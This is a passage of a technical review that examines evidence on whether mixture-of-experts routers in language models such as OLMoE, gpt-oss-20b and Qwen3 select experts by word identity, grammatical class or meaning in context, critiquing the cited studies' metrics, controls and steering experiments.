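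Specialization was strongest for punctuation. In the layer of Phi-3.5-MoE where each class was most concentrated, the top two experts received 85% of the selections for punctuation, 62% for verbs, 61% for nouns and 58% for adjectives. The result for punctuation is the least surprising, because commas and periods make up most of the class. If each accounted for 45% of punctuation, and a fixed table that assigned words to experts at random gave them different pairs of experts, the top two experts would receive about 45% of the selections. The same table would spread thousands of nouns almost evenly across the experts, so the top two would receive near 12.5%.

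The 61% for nouns is therefore better evidence that a router groups words by grammatical class. The score compares each class with uniform routing, so some of the 61% could come from certain experts receiving more tokens than others, but not all of it, because the divergence from the corpus would be zero if every expert received the same mix of classes. The router could still be grouping nouns by their token IDs, without using the sentence to tell whether a particular "bank" is a noun.

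### Predicting the experts from the word

Antoine and colleagues predicted a property of the word from its experts. Lasy and colleagues instead measured how well the word predicts the experts. They counted how often each token ID went to each expert in a training set. For new text, they predicted that a token would go to the experts that had received it most often. A second version used both the current token and the one before it.

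The table compares both lookups with the classifiers trained on dictionary features. The scores are F1 averaged over experts, measured on about a million tokens. Both routers select one eighth of their experts, so choosing that many at random would score about 0.125 in either model.

| Model and layer | Current token | Current and previous token | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 11 | 0.564 | 0.633 | 0.740 |
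| gpt-oss-20b, layer 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.569 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.702 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 | 0.730 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 | 0.439 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 | 0.789 |

If the lookup predicts as many experts as the router selects, a score of 0.564 means that it gets roughly four and a half of OLMoE's eight selected experts right, and a score of 0.296 means that it gets a little over one of gpt-oss-20b's four right. If routing depended only on the token, the lookup would score close to 1, apart from errors on rare words, so neither model's routing is close to token-only in these layers. But words alone predict the experts far better than chance, especially in OLMoE.

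Lasy and colleagues conclude that token statistics are a poor proxy for routing. This seems right for layers 12 and 20 of gpt-oss-20b, where the features score more than twice as high as the single-token lookup. In OLMoE, pairs of tokens score within 0.11 of the features. They also score close to the features in layers 4 and 16 of gpt-oss-20b, but layer 16 is the one layer where the features score lower than raw coordinates of the hidden state (0.559).

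The gap between the F1 scores for words (0.564) and dictionary features (0.740) doesn't measure how much routing depends on meaning. Many of the features stand for words, so part of their score reflects words too. The rest could come from grammar, position or the word the model is about to predict. The ratio of the two scores, 76%, isn't the share of predictable routing that words explain, for the same reason and because F1 scores don't add up like shares of a whole.

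The two methods also generalize differently. A token-only router might send all words for injuries to the same experts. If "haematoma" is missing from the training set, the lookup cannot predict its experts. A feature for injuries may still be active on the word, and the classifier can then predict the right experts. The features would therefore predict routing better than the lookup even though the router ignored context. This should matter little for single tokens, since common words make up most of any text. But a million tokens contain many pairs that occur only once, so the scores for pairs are probably too low.

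A fairer test would train one classifier on the token ID alone and another on the token ID plus the features. If the second predicted routing better for tokens that appear often in the training data, the features would have to contain information about routing that the token ID doesn't.

Word pairs also worked surprisingly well as a basis for written descriptions. In the detection test on gpt-oss-20b, descriptions based on lists of frequent pairs averaged 0.417, the same as those based on whole passages, while those based on single tokens averaged 0.352. So whole passages gave the language model that wrote the descriptions no measurable advantage over two adjacent words, unless the passages were grouped by feature, as in RouterInterp.

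### Frequency or grammar

A router that seems to follow grammar might only be following word frequency. Function words such as "the", "of" and "were" are among the most common words in English, so an expert for frequent tokens would look like an expert for grammar. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested this explanation in their small models (76–84 million parameters), which use cosine similarity to choose among one-neuron experts.

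Comparing three groups of tokens tests whether routing depends on word frequency or grammar. Function words made up 24.7% of the text, the 50 most frequent content words (such as "time", "city" and "Australian") 2.5%, and rare content words 38.4%. The router should place the 50 frequent content words near the function words if it routes by frequency, and near the rare content words if it routes by grammar.

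To decide between the two, Ternovtsii and Bilak used the silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping fits the distances between points. For a token whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, the score is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

The score approaches 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and is about 0 when they overlap completely. Grouping by grammar scored higher than grouping by frequency in all eight layers, and the gap tended to grow with depth (rank correlation of 0.81).

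This is decent evidence against frequency as the main explanation, although it depends on few words. If function words count as frequent, the two groupings differ only in where they put the 50 frequent content words, which make up about 4% of the tokens in the three groups. Grammar's lead over frequency grows in deeper layers, but that doesn't mean grammar explains more of the routing there. Grammar was already ahead in the first layer, although the paper's abstract describes early layers as separating tokens by frequency and deeper ones by syntax.

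Ternovtsii and Bilak then chose 15 pairs, each with a function word and a content word whose frequencies differed by less than a factor of two. The router separated function words from content words in every layer, with silhouette scores between 0.18 and 0.46. Some separation would appear even if the router ignored grammar, because occurrences of the same word lie close together. Suppose all occurrences of a word coincide exactly, all different words are equally far apart, and each group contains 15 equally common words. Then $a$, the mean distance from an occurrence to the rest of its own group, is 14/15 of $b$, its mean distance to the other group, and any division of the words into two such groups scores 1/15, or about 0.07. The observed scores are well above this, so the router appears to group function words together.

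A fixed table of token IDs could produce the same result, because whether a word is a function word depends almost entirely on the word itself. The result therefore doesn't show that the router analyzes syntax in context. The test also only distinguishes function words from other words, so it doesn't show whether the router separates nouns from verbs, or "bank" the noun from "bank" the verb.

Some experts specialize heavily in function words. In the first layer, 77 of 1,024 experts met a strict criterion (an odds ratio above 10), and function words made up more than 98% of the tokens that reached the most specialized ones. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe one that groups "both" and "each" with "were" and "are", and take this as evidence that syntactic role matters more than frequency. The words differ in frequency, but they don't share a syntactic role, since "were" is a verb and "each" is not.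 The example better fits an expert for function words in general. In another study by the same researchers, language-model judges classed 44–54% of experts as syntactic, but the judges saw only lists of words.

### Why the answers differ between models

*OpenMoE* also reports the token-ID pattern clearly in DeepSeek-MoE, but not in Mixtral. Like Muennighoff and colleagues, the paper suggests that Mixtral's trainers copied its experts from a dense model. Mixtral would then have learned routing from hidden states that already represented meaning in context, whereas OpenMoE and DeepSeek-MoE learned routing from scratch, when hidden states still contained little beyond the word. The explanation is plausible, but Mixtral's origin is an inference, since Jiang and colleagues don't describe how they initialized the experts.

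The share of experts that a router selects may matter as much. Mixtral and DBRX both select a quarter of their experts, and both have much lower divergences in the part-of-speech table than the other four models. In a balanced layer of either model, an expert can receive tokens of one class at most four times as often as it receives tokens overall. In Qwen1.5-MoE the limit is fifteen times. Qwen1.5-MoE was also built from a dense model but has the highest divergence of the six, so starting from a dense model doesn't always prevent experts from specializing by word class. The specialization scores also differ less than they seem to. Their excess over uniform routing ranges only from 34% of the largest possible excess for Mixtral to 42% for OLMoE.

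Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, that OpenMoE's routing didn't depend on context because the model had too little training. They didn't test this, and there is some evidence against it. The routing of "ed" and "an" hardly changed between OpenMoE's checkpoints, and DeepSeek-MoE shows the same pattern after two trillion training tokens, about twice as many as OpenMoE. These results don't rule out that much longer training would change the routing.

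How much of the routing the current token explains depends on the layer. In gpt-oss-20b, the token predicts routing best in layer 4, worst in layer 12 and slightly better after that. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* found a similar dip in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts in each of 40 layers. The model wrote 851 versions of a sorting function in C. The study aligned programs that compiled to identical machine instructions and compared the experts selected at matching positions. Where both programs had the same token, they shared about seven of eight experts in the first layer and about six in layer 20. Where the tokens differed, they shared about one expert in the first layer and three in layer 14.

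The paper interprets this as a shift from token identity in the first layers to context in the middle ones. Tests on other models also found that routing in the middle layers was largely independent of surface features, but the numbers here overstate both effects. The programs were nearly identical and all answered one prompt, so matching tokens also had similar contexts. When the programs compiled differently, matching tokens shared only about five experts in layer 20. Some of the overlap between different tokens comes from a few frequently used experts, one of which the router selected at 67% of all positions in layer 14, but the paper's random baseline assumes that the router uses all experts equally.

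*OpenMoE* reports no significant differences between layers, but its 8-billion-parameter model has a mixture-of-experts layer in only one of every six blocks, or four in total. So few layers were unlikely to show a dip in the middle.

Words predict routing much better in OLMoE than in gpt-oss-20b, and the choice of layer doesn't explain the difference. Layer 11 is about two thirds of the way through OLMoE. At the same relative depth in gpt-oss-20b, layer 16, the current-token lookup scores only 0.343. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b is about four times as large, which leaves fewer examples per token ID and should lower the lookup's score. But vocabulary size can't be the main reason for the low scores in the middle layers, because the lookup scores 0.472 in layer 4 with the same vocabulary. The two models also differ in size, training data and training method, and no experiment has varied these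 one at a time.

All of these lookups use the word the router receives, so a low score in a late layer may only mean that routing depends on the predicted word instead, as in OLMoE's later layers. The predicted word doesn't fully determine routing either. In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, the experts active when a Qwen model produced its end-of-answer marker still identified which of ten problems it had been solving, with less than 5% mixing between problems. Lasy and colleagues could have added a lookup based on the current and next tokens together to show how much of the features' lead in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b comes from information about the next word.

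## Tests that change the word or the context separately

In ordinary text, words and meanings usually change together, so it is hard to tell which one determines the routing. Researchers can separate the two by changing one at a time. If an expert specializes in a meaning, the router should send two senses of the same word to different experts, and different words with the same meaning to the same expert. The first test, which keeps the word fixed, applies the idea behind conditional mutual information to chosen examples.

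A router can pass both tests by using the topic of the sentence instead of the meaning of each word. If it sends every word in a sentence about mortgages to one expert, even "the", it will separate the two senses of "bank" and keep "bank" and "lender" together. A third comparison, with an unrelated word in the same sentence, identifies such a router.

| What the router follows | "Bank" in two senses | "Bank" and "lender" in one sentence | "Bank" and "window" in one sentence |
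|---|---|---|---|
| Token ID, random table | Same experts | Different | Different |
| Token ID, related words grouped | Same | Same | Different |
| Current and previous word, random table | Different | Different | Different |
| Subject of the sentence | Different | Same | Same |
| Meaning of the word in context | Different | Same | Different |

The third row applies when a different word precedes "bank" in each sense. A late-layer router that chooses experts based on the word the model is about to predict could also produce the pattern in the last row, because a word's meaning affects what comes next. Real routers probably combine several of these influences, so researchers measure how much the selected experts overlap.

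### One word in two senses

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues ran the first test on DeepSeek-R1, Mixtral-8x7B and Mixtral-8x22B in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (2025). They used 1,000 sentence pairs from *WiC* (2018), a dataset in which both sentences of a pair contain the same noun or verb, used in either the same sense or different senses. The sentences are usage examples from WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary. Because the word keeps its part of speech, a router can't pass the test just by separating the noun "bank" from the verb "bank".

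For each pair and layer, Olson and colleagues counted the experts that both uses shared and corrected the count for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

Two random selections of $k$ out of $N$ experts have $k^2/N$ experts in common on average, which is 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1 (8 of 256) and 0.5 for Mixtral (2 of 8). If two uses of a word share five experts in DeepSeek-R1, the score is 0.61.

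Pairs with the same sense overlapped more than pairs with different senses in all three models, and the gap was larger in the middle layers. The differences were statistically clear (t = 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1, 11.1 for Mixtral-8x22B and 7.8 for Mixtral-8x7B). Assuming equal numbers of each kind of pair and roughly normal scores, a random same-sense pair would overlap more than a random different-sense pair about 71%, 69% and 64% of the time, respectively.

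The effect is small in absolute terms. Olson and colleagues later extended the study to six models, including Llama-4 models, and the gaps stayed within about 0.06. For a model that selects 8 of 256 experts, a gap of 0.06 is less than half an expert, so changing a word's sense replaces very few experts beyond those replaced by changing the sentence alone.

Olson and colleagues also found that the gap grew with model size. The two Mixtral models are the better evidence for this, because both select 2 of 8 experts. DeepSeek-R1 has 32 times as many experts per layer, and Olson and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might allow finer distinctions.

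The gap rules out a router that uses only the token, but sense may not explain all of it. Two dictionary examples of one sense probably have more similar topics and neighboring words than examples of two different senses, so a router that responded to topic would also show a gap. Measuring the overlap for other words in the same sentences would show how much of the gap comes from topic.

The prompt may also enlarge the effect. Olson and colleagues asked the model to define the target word in context, and they began its reasoning with a statement that it needed to work out the meaning. So they measured routing when the sense mattered most and the model was about to write different definitions. The effect might be smaller when a model only reads the word.

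The material is also limited because the task has no list of senses, so the examples and the annotators' judgments determine how different two uses must be to count as different meanings (*WiC is Not WSD*, 2026). Lexicographers also choose examples that make senses easy to distinguish, and senses are often harder to distinguish in ordinary text.

### What one word pair can support

The "bank" example of Ternovtsii and Bilak seems to show a much stronger effect. In one of their small models, which selects four experts at each of three successive steps within a layer, 86% of the experts selected for "bank" differed between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The reported overlap (shared experts divided by all distinct experts) was 14.3% at the first two steps and 33.3% at the third.

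These percentages correspond to one shared expert out of four, then two out of four. At the first step, there were seven distinct experts across the two uses, and six of them served only one use, which gives the 86%. For each use taken separately, three of the four experts, or 75%, were not shared. Two random selections of four from 1,024 experts would share an expert less than 2% of the time, so even one shared expert is well above chance.

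The pair shows that context can change most of the experts a word goes to, but not that the change of sense was responsible, because there is no same-sense pair for comparison. If "bank" in "the central bank" and "a small commercial bank" also shared only one expert, the original pair would not be evidence that meaning affects routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak report that the shared experts mostly promote function words, but that doesn't supply the missing comparison.

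Context can also change routing gradually while the word stays the same. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* compared 20 pairs of programs that began identically and then branched. Right after the branch, matching tokens shared about six of eight experts, but after 200 more tokens they shared fewer than four. Where the tokens differed, the overlap fell from about three experts to just over one. Only 2% of positions had matching tokens by that point, so their later figure comes from few examples. The word still mattered after the contexts diverged, but much of the original overlap depended on context.

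If the active experts change with context, that doesn't by itself show sensitivity to word sense. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* found that the experts active when gpt-oss produced the marker that opens its final answer separated low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings with less than 1% mixing, even though the marker has the same function in all three.

### Different words with one meaning

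In the extended study, Olson and colleagues also kept the sentence fixed and replaced the target word with similar or dissimilar words. Similar words shared more experts with the original than dissimilar ones did. The sentence's topic is unlikely to explain this difference, since both kinds of replacement leave most of the sentence unchanged.

The replacements came from a dataset that Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) describe in *Swords*. To build it, they took candidate words from a thesaurus that ignores context and had people judge which ones fit each sentence. For "bank" in a sentence about a canoe, such a thesaurus might suggest both "shore" and "lender", but only "shore" would fit the sentence.

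This allows a stronger test than a comparison with arbitrary words. A fixed table of token IDs could send "bank" and "shore" to the same experts because the words are related, but it couldn't make "bank" overlap more with "shore" in the canoe sentence and more with "lender" in the mortgage sentence. To test for that reversal, researchers would compare the same candidates in both sentences. An average over all sentences is weaker evidence, because a table could reflect each word's most common sense and still score fairly well.

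Olson and colleagues looked for a broader kind of shared meaning in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on about 200,000 tokens the model wrote while playing a scientific discovery game. One feature was active on "Wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt", and tokens with this feature often went to the same few experts. They conclude that experts also specialize by thought process.

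Their lists seem to support a simpler explanation, that some experts receive many tokens throughout the game, whatever the thought. Expert 15 is among the five most common experts for 56 of the 57 tokens listed under six other features, even though these tokens are as varied as "hypothesis", "floor", "formatted" and "854". An average expert in this model would receive about 3% of tokens. Dividing each expert's share of a feature's tokens by its share of all tokens would correct for this.

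### What the router can read

All these tests treat the router as a black box, but its linear form permits a more direct approach. Ye and colleagues use the singular value decomposition of the router matrix, $R = U \Sigma V^\top$, keeping only the columns of $V$ with non-zero singular values. They then split the hidden state into two perpendicular parts:

$$h^{\text{vis}} = V V^\top h, \qquad h^{\text{blind}} = h - h^{\text{vis}}$$

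Since $R h^{\text{blind}} = 0$, changing the blind part doesn't change any expert's score. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, and two experts' scores equal the first and second coordinates. For $h = (2, 1, 5)$, the visible part is $(2, 1, 0)$ and the blind part is $(0, 0, 5)$. Replacing the 5 with 500 wouldn't change which expert the router chooses.

The visible part can't have more dimensions than the layer has experts, so in gpt-oss-20b it has at most 32 of 2,880. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on each part. The visible part predicted the current layer's top expert with about 99% accuracy, but the next layer's with only about 35%. The blind part predicted the next layer's with 65–75% accuracy. So information that has no effect on one router often affects the next, after attention and the experts have changed the hidden state.

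Ye and colleagues then measured how much information each part contained about the token ID, the language and the position in the text. In all six models they tested, including OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the blind part contained more of this information at every layer. The gap was largest in the middle layers and narrowed in the first and last ones. They conclude that word identity doesn't drive routing in the middle of the network.

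That conclusion is too strong. The lookup by Lasy and colleagues predicted experts from the current token well above chance even in the middle layers, so the visible part must contain something that correlates with the word.

The comparison also favors the blind part, which has almost 90 times as many dimensions in gpt-oss-20b. Any 32 dimensions would probably reveal less about the word than the other 2,848, but Ye and colleagues didn't compare the visible part with random subspaces of the same size. The token identity test covered only the 100 most common token IDs, which are probably mostly punctuation and function words.

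### Paths through several layers

Ye and colleagues accept that a single expert serves unrelated concepts, as the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis also holds. They look for meaning instead in the path formed by the highest-scoring expert in each layer. In their best-known example, Qwen3-30B-A3B processed 500 colons used in three ways: before a type in Python code, before a list or explanation, and between hours and minutes. The three uses followed visibly different paths through the model's 48 layers. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) later found that the uses went to different experts in 26 of 32 layers.

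This rules out a router that uses only the token itself, but it doesn't show whether the router responds to the colon's function or to the neighboring tokens. In a time such as "09:30", a digit comes before the colon and another is likely to follow, while the colon in a type annotation usually follows a variable name. A router that recognized digits on either side could pick out clock times without any concept of time. Colons in scores or ratios, such as "3:2", would be a useful control because they also sit between digits.

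For the opposite test, Ye and colleagues collected the paths of about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings. One group contained English and Chinese words for exhibitions, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese term for blood lipids. A third contained brand names, including Adidas and McDonald.

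Some of this coherence comes from dividing the tokens so finely. Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, and two tokens share a path only if their top experts agree in all nine layers. Such tokens will usually have similar hidden states, whether or not the layers combine simple concepts into complex ones. Paths therefore look more monosemantic than experts partly because they divide the tokens into many small groups, while the experts in a layer divide them into only 32 large ones.

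*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that tokens concentrate in a small fraction of the possible paths, both in its own design and in a model with independent routers. But gpt-oss-20b has so many possible paths that 10 million tokens could occupy at most one in 3.5 million of them, however the router behaved. A more informative test would compare how often tokens share a path with how often they would if each layer's routing were independent.

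Studies of multilingual models have repeatedly found that languages share experts mainly in the middle layers. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* found this pattern for pairs of English, Chinese and Arabic. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also reports that steering the routers toward the experts used for English consistently improved results in other languages. This suggests that the shared experts are useful, but not that each one handles a particular concept.

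*RA-MoE* (2026) followed a DeepSeek-V2 model as it solved the same grade-school math problems in three languages. A common set of experts received average routing weight of 0.184 in English, 0.183 in Chinese and 0.175 in Spanish. The languages share few words, but math problems often contain the same digits and operators in all three, which could account for some of the overlap in routing. Repeating the comparison without those tokens would show whether the words themselves go to the same experts.

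### Distinct tokens in coherent clusters

Ye and colleagues' most useful result on word-level specialization comes from comparing clusters. At each of nine layers in gpt-oss-20b, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters, once using the visible part of the hidden state, once using the blind part and once using the whole. They then grouped tokens that shared a cluster at all nine layers. All three versions have the same number of possible groups, so differences in how finely they divide the tokens can't easily explain the results.

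They sampled 100 groups of each kind and used automated scoring to discard any that seemed uninterpretable. For the rest, they counted the distinct token IDs among ten samples.

| Part of the hidden state | Groups that passed the screen | Distinct token IDs in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Router-blind | At least 95% | 1.1 |
| Whole | At least 95% | 1.4 |
| Router-visible | At least 95% | 4.3 |

The screen hardly distinguished among the three, which is why a count of distinct tokens should accompany any coherence score.

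A count of 4.3 still falls short of a group defined by meaning alone, because each token ID appears more than twice on average. The visible part may also mix more words because it has fewer dimensions to separate them. Clustering in a random 32-dimensional subspace would show how much of the difference comes from the number of dimensions. Random mixing alone would probably make more groups uninterpretable, so the high pass rate is some evidence of shared function, though the screen seems lenient.

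The count measures only one of the two requirements. A fixed table that kept translations together would score well even though it ignored context. A low count also doesn't prove that a group is purely lexical. Ten colons that all came before Python types would count as one token ID, yet the group would have separated one use of the colon from the others. Ye and colleagues could test for this by checking whether each sense of an ambiguous word has its own groups.

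### Similar hidden states

Wang and colleagues offer an account of routing that needs no concepts: a linear router gives similar scores to similar hidden states. In terms of the visible part, the relation is

$$\lVert R h_i - R h_j \rVert = \lVert R (h_i^{\text{vis}} - h_j^{\text{vis}}) \rVert \leq \lVert R \rVert \, \lVert h_i^{\text{vis}} - h_j^{\text{vis}} \rVert.$$

Their own bound is tighter because it uses the directions in which hidden states vary most. The relation also explains why very different states can get the same scores, since they may differ only in the part that does not affect the scores. Wang and colleagues describe similar hidden states as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but their measurements support only sufficiency.

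On this account, specialization is a property of how the model arranges its hidden states, and the router only reflects that arrangement. Experts can still specialize by concept. If the model places "lender" near "bank" in the mortgage sentence and far from "bank" in the canoe sentence, a linear router can follow the concept. But shared experts are weaker evidence of shared meaning, because similar hidden states may reflect the word, the grammar, the writing style or the expected next word.

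The router also has more influence than this account suggests, because training determines which directions of the hidden state it uses. Clusters based on the whole hidden state contained 1.4 distinct tokens in ten, compared with 4.3 for clusters based on the part visible to the router. If routing only mirrored overall similarity, these numbers should have been closer, although the difference in size complicates this comparison too.

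Wang and colleagues tested whether models route text with the same content to the same experts. They ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition math problems through three mixture-of-experts models and compared which experts each solution activated. Different models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to different problems. Two solutions to the same problem by the same model shared more. How a solution is written seems to affect routing about as much as which problem it solves.

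The solutions all concern competition mathematics, so the test covers a narrow range of subjects. Combining the experts used over a whole solution could also hide differences at particular words. The test is therefore good evidence against inferring a problem's content directly from expert use, but it doesn't show that routers ignore the sense of a word.

If two senses of a word share late-layer experts in a prompt, that may be weak evidence that the model treats them alike when it writes. While gpt-oss-20b processed a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, its last layers used almost identical experts for both. The experts differed once the model began writing its answer. When Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen using one paragraph of text, prediction loss on prompts rose by less than 10%.

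### Steering toward an expert

Overlap can't show whether the experts affect what the model does with a concept. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested this by intervening in their small models, in which each expert is a single neuron. To steer toward an expert, they shifted each token's position in the router's space toward that expert and let the router choose as usual.

Steering toward a "temporal" expert raised the probability of temporal words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts, with an increase on 43 of them. The middle half of the results ranged from 124% to 549%. Some prompts, such as "The recipe calls for", had nothing to do with time. The same method raised the probability of geographic words by a median of 56%.

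The result confirms that the expert promotes certain words, but its label already came from the words its output direction promotes, so those words should become more likely when the router selects the expert more often. The median increase of 321% is also only a relative change, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.42% would be an increase of about that size.

If steering affected the concept of time, it would change more than the words on the list. It might change the model's answer about which of two events came first, or raise the probability of dates and of temporal words in another language. It should also not affect "before" in "he stood before the judge", where the word refers to place. Ternovtsii and Bilak report no tests of this kind.

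They also blocked single experts. Blocking one temporal expert lowered the probability of temporal words by 33.7%, and blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23.2%. Blocking random experts had no effect, but a random expert out of 1,024 is rarely among the four that the router selects, so blocking it usually changes nothing. Blocking a selected expert with a similar weight would have been a better control. For number words and connectives, even blocking the labelled expert had almost no effect, apparently because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts.

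### Steering across languages

Athmaram and colleagues ran a stronger test on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They identified the path of experts that the router most often chose for Chinese religious words in layers 16 to 31, then favored those experts while the model continued 60 neutral English prompts. English religious words became 7.1 times as probable as under a random path, and a second list of words, which wasn't used to build the path, became 12.4 times as probable. The Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the path can't have worked by repeating the tokens that defined it.

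This is the best causal evidence so far that a set of experts can promote a subject instead of one list of words. But the measured probability rose only from 0.12% to 0.83%, and the generated text barely changed. Favoring the path for clock times after a colon in Python code had a much larger effect, raising the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that one digit makes more digits likely, whereas a single religious word doesn't start a run of others.

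Of the nine concepts tested, only religion and money had strong effects. Law had a weak effect, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. The money path raised the words on its main list but not those on the second list. The nature path raised religious words and slightly lowered nature words, so the words used to build a path don't reliably show what it will promote.

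The intervention also exaggerates normal routing. It gave each favored expert a weight of about 0.96, while the top expert usually has about 0.42. With the weight set to 0.42, the religion path still raised the probability of words on the main list to 3.45 times normal, but the increase for the second list was no longer statistically significant. In OLMoE, the religion path didn't raise the probability of religious words above normal when Athmaram and colleagues kept the selected experts' total weight at its usual level.

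Athmaram and colleagues also removed one expert that the model had selected on its own for a religious prompt. The probability of religious words fell by only 0.09 percentage points more than when they removed a comparable expert, and the confidence interval included zero. Other experts may have compensated for the missing one. They haven't yet removed a whole path, which would test whether the model needs the experts in it when it writes about religion.
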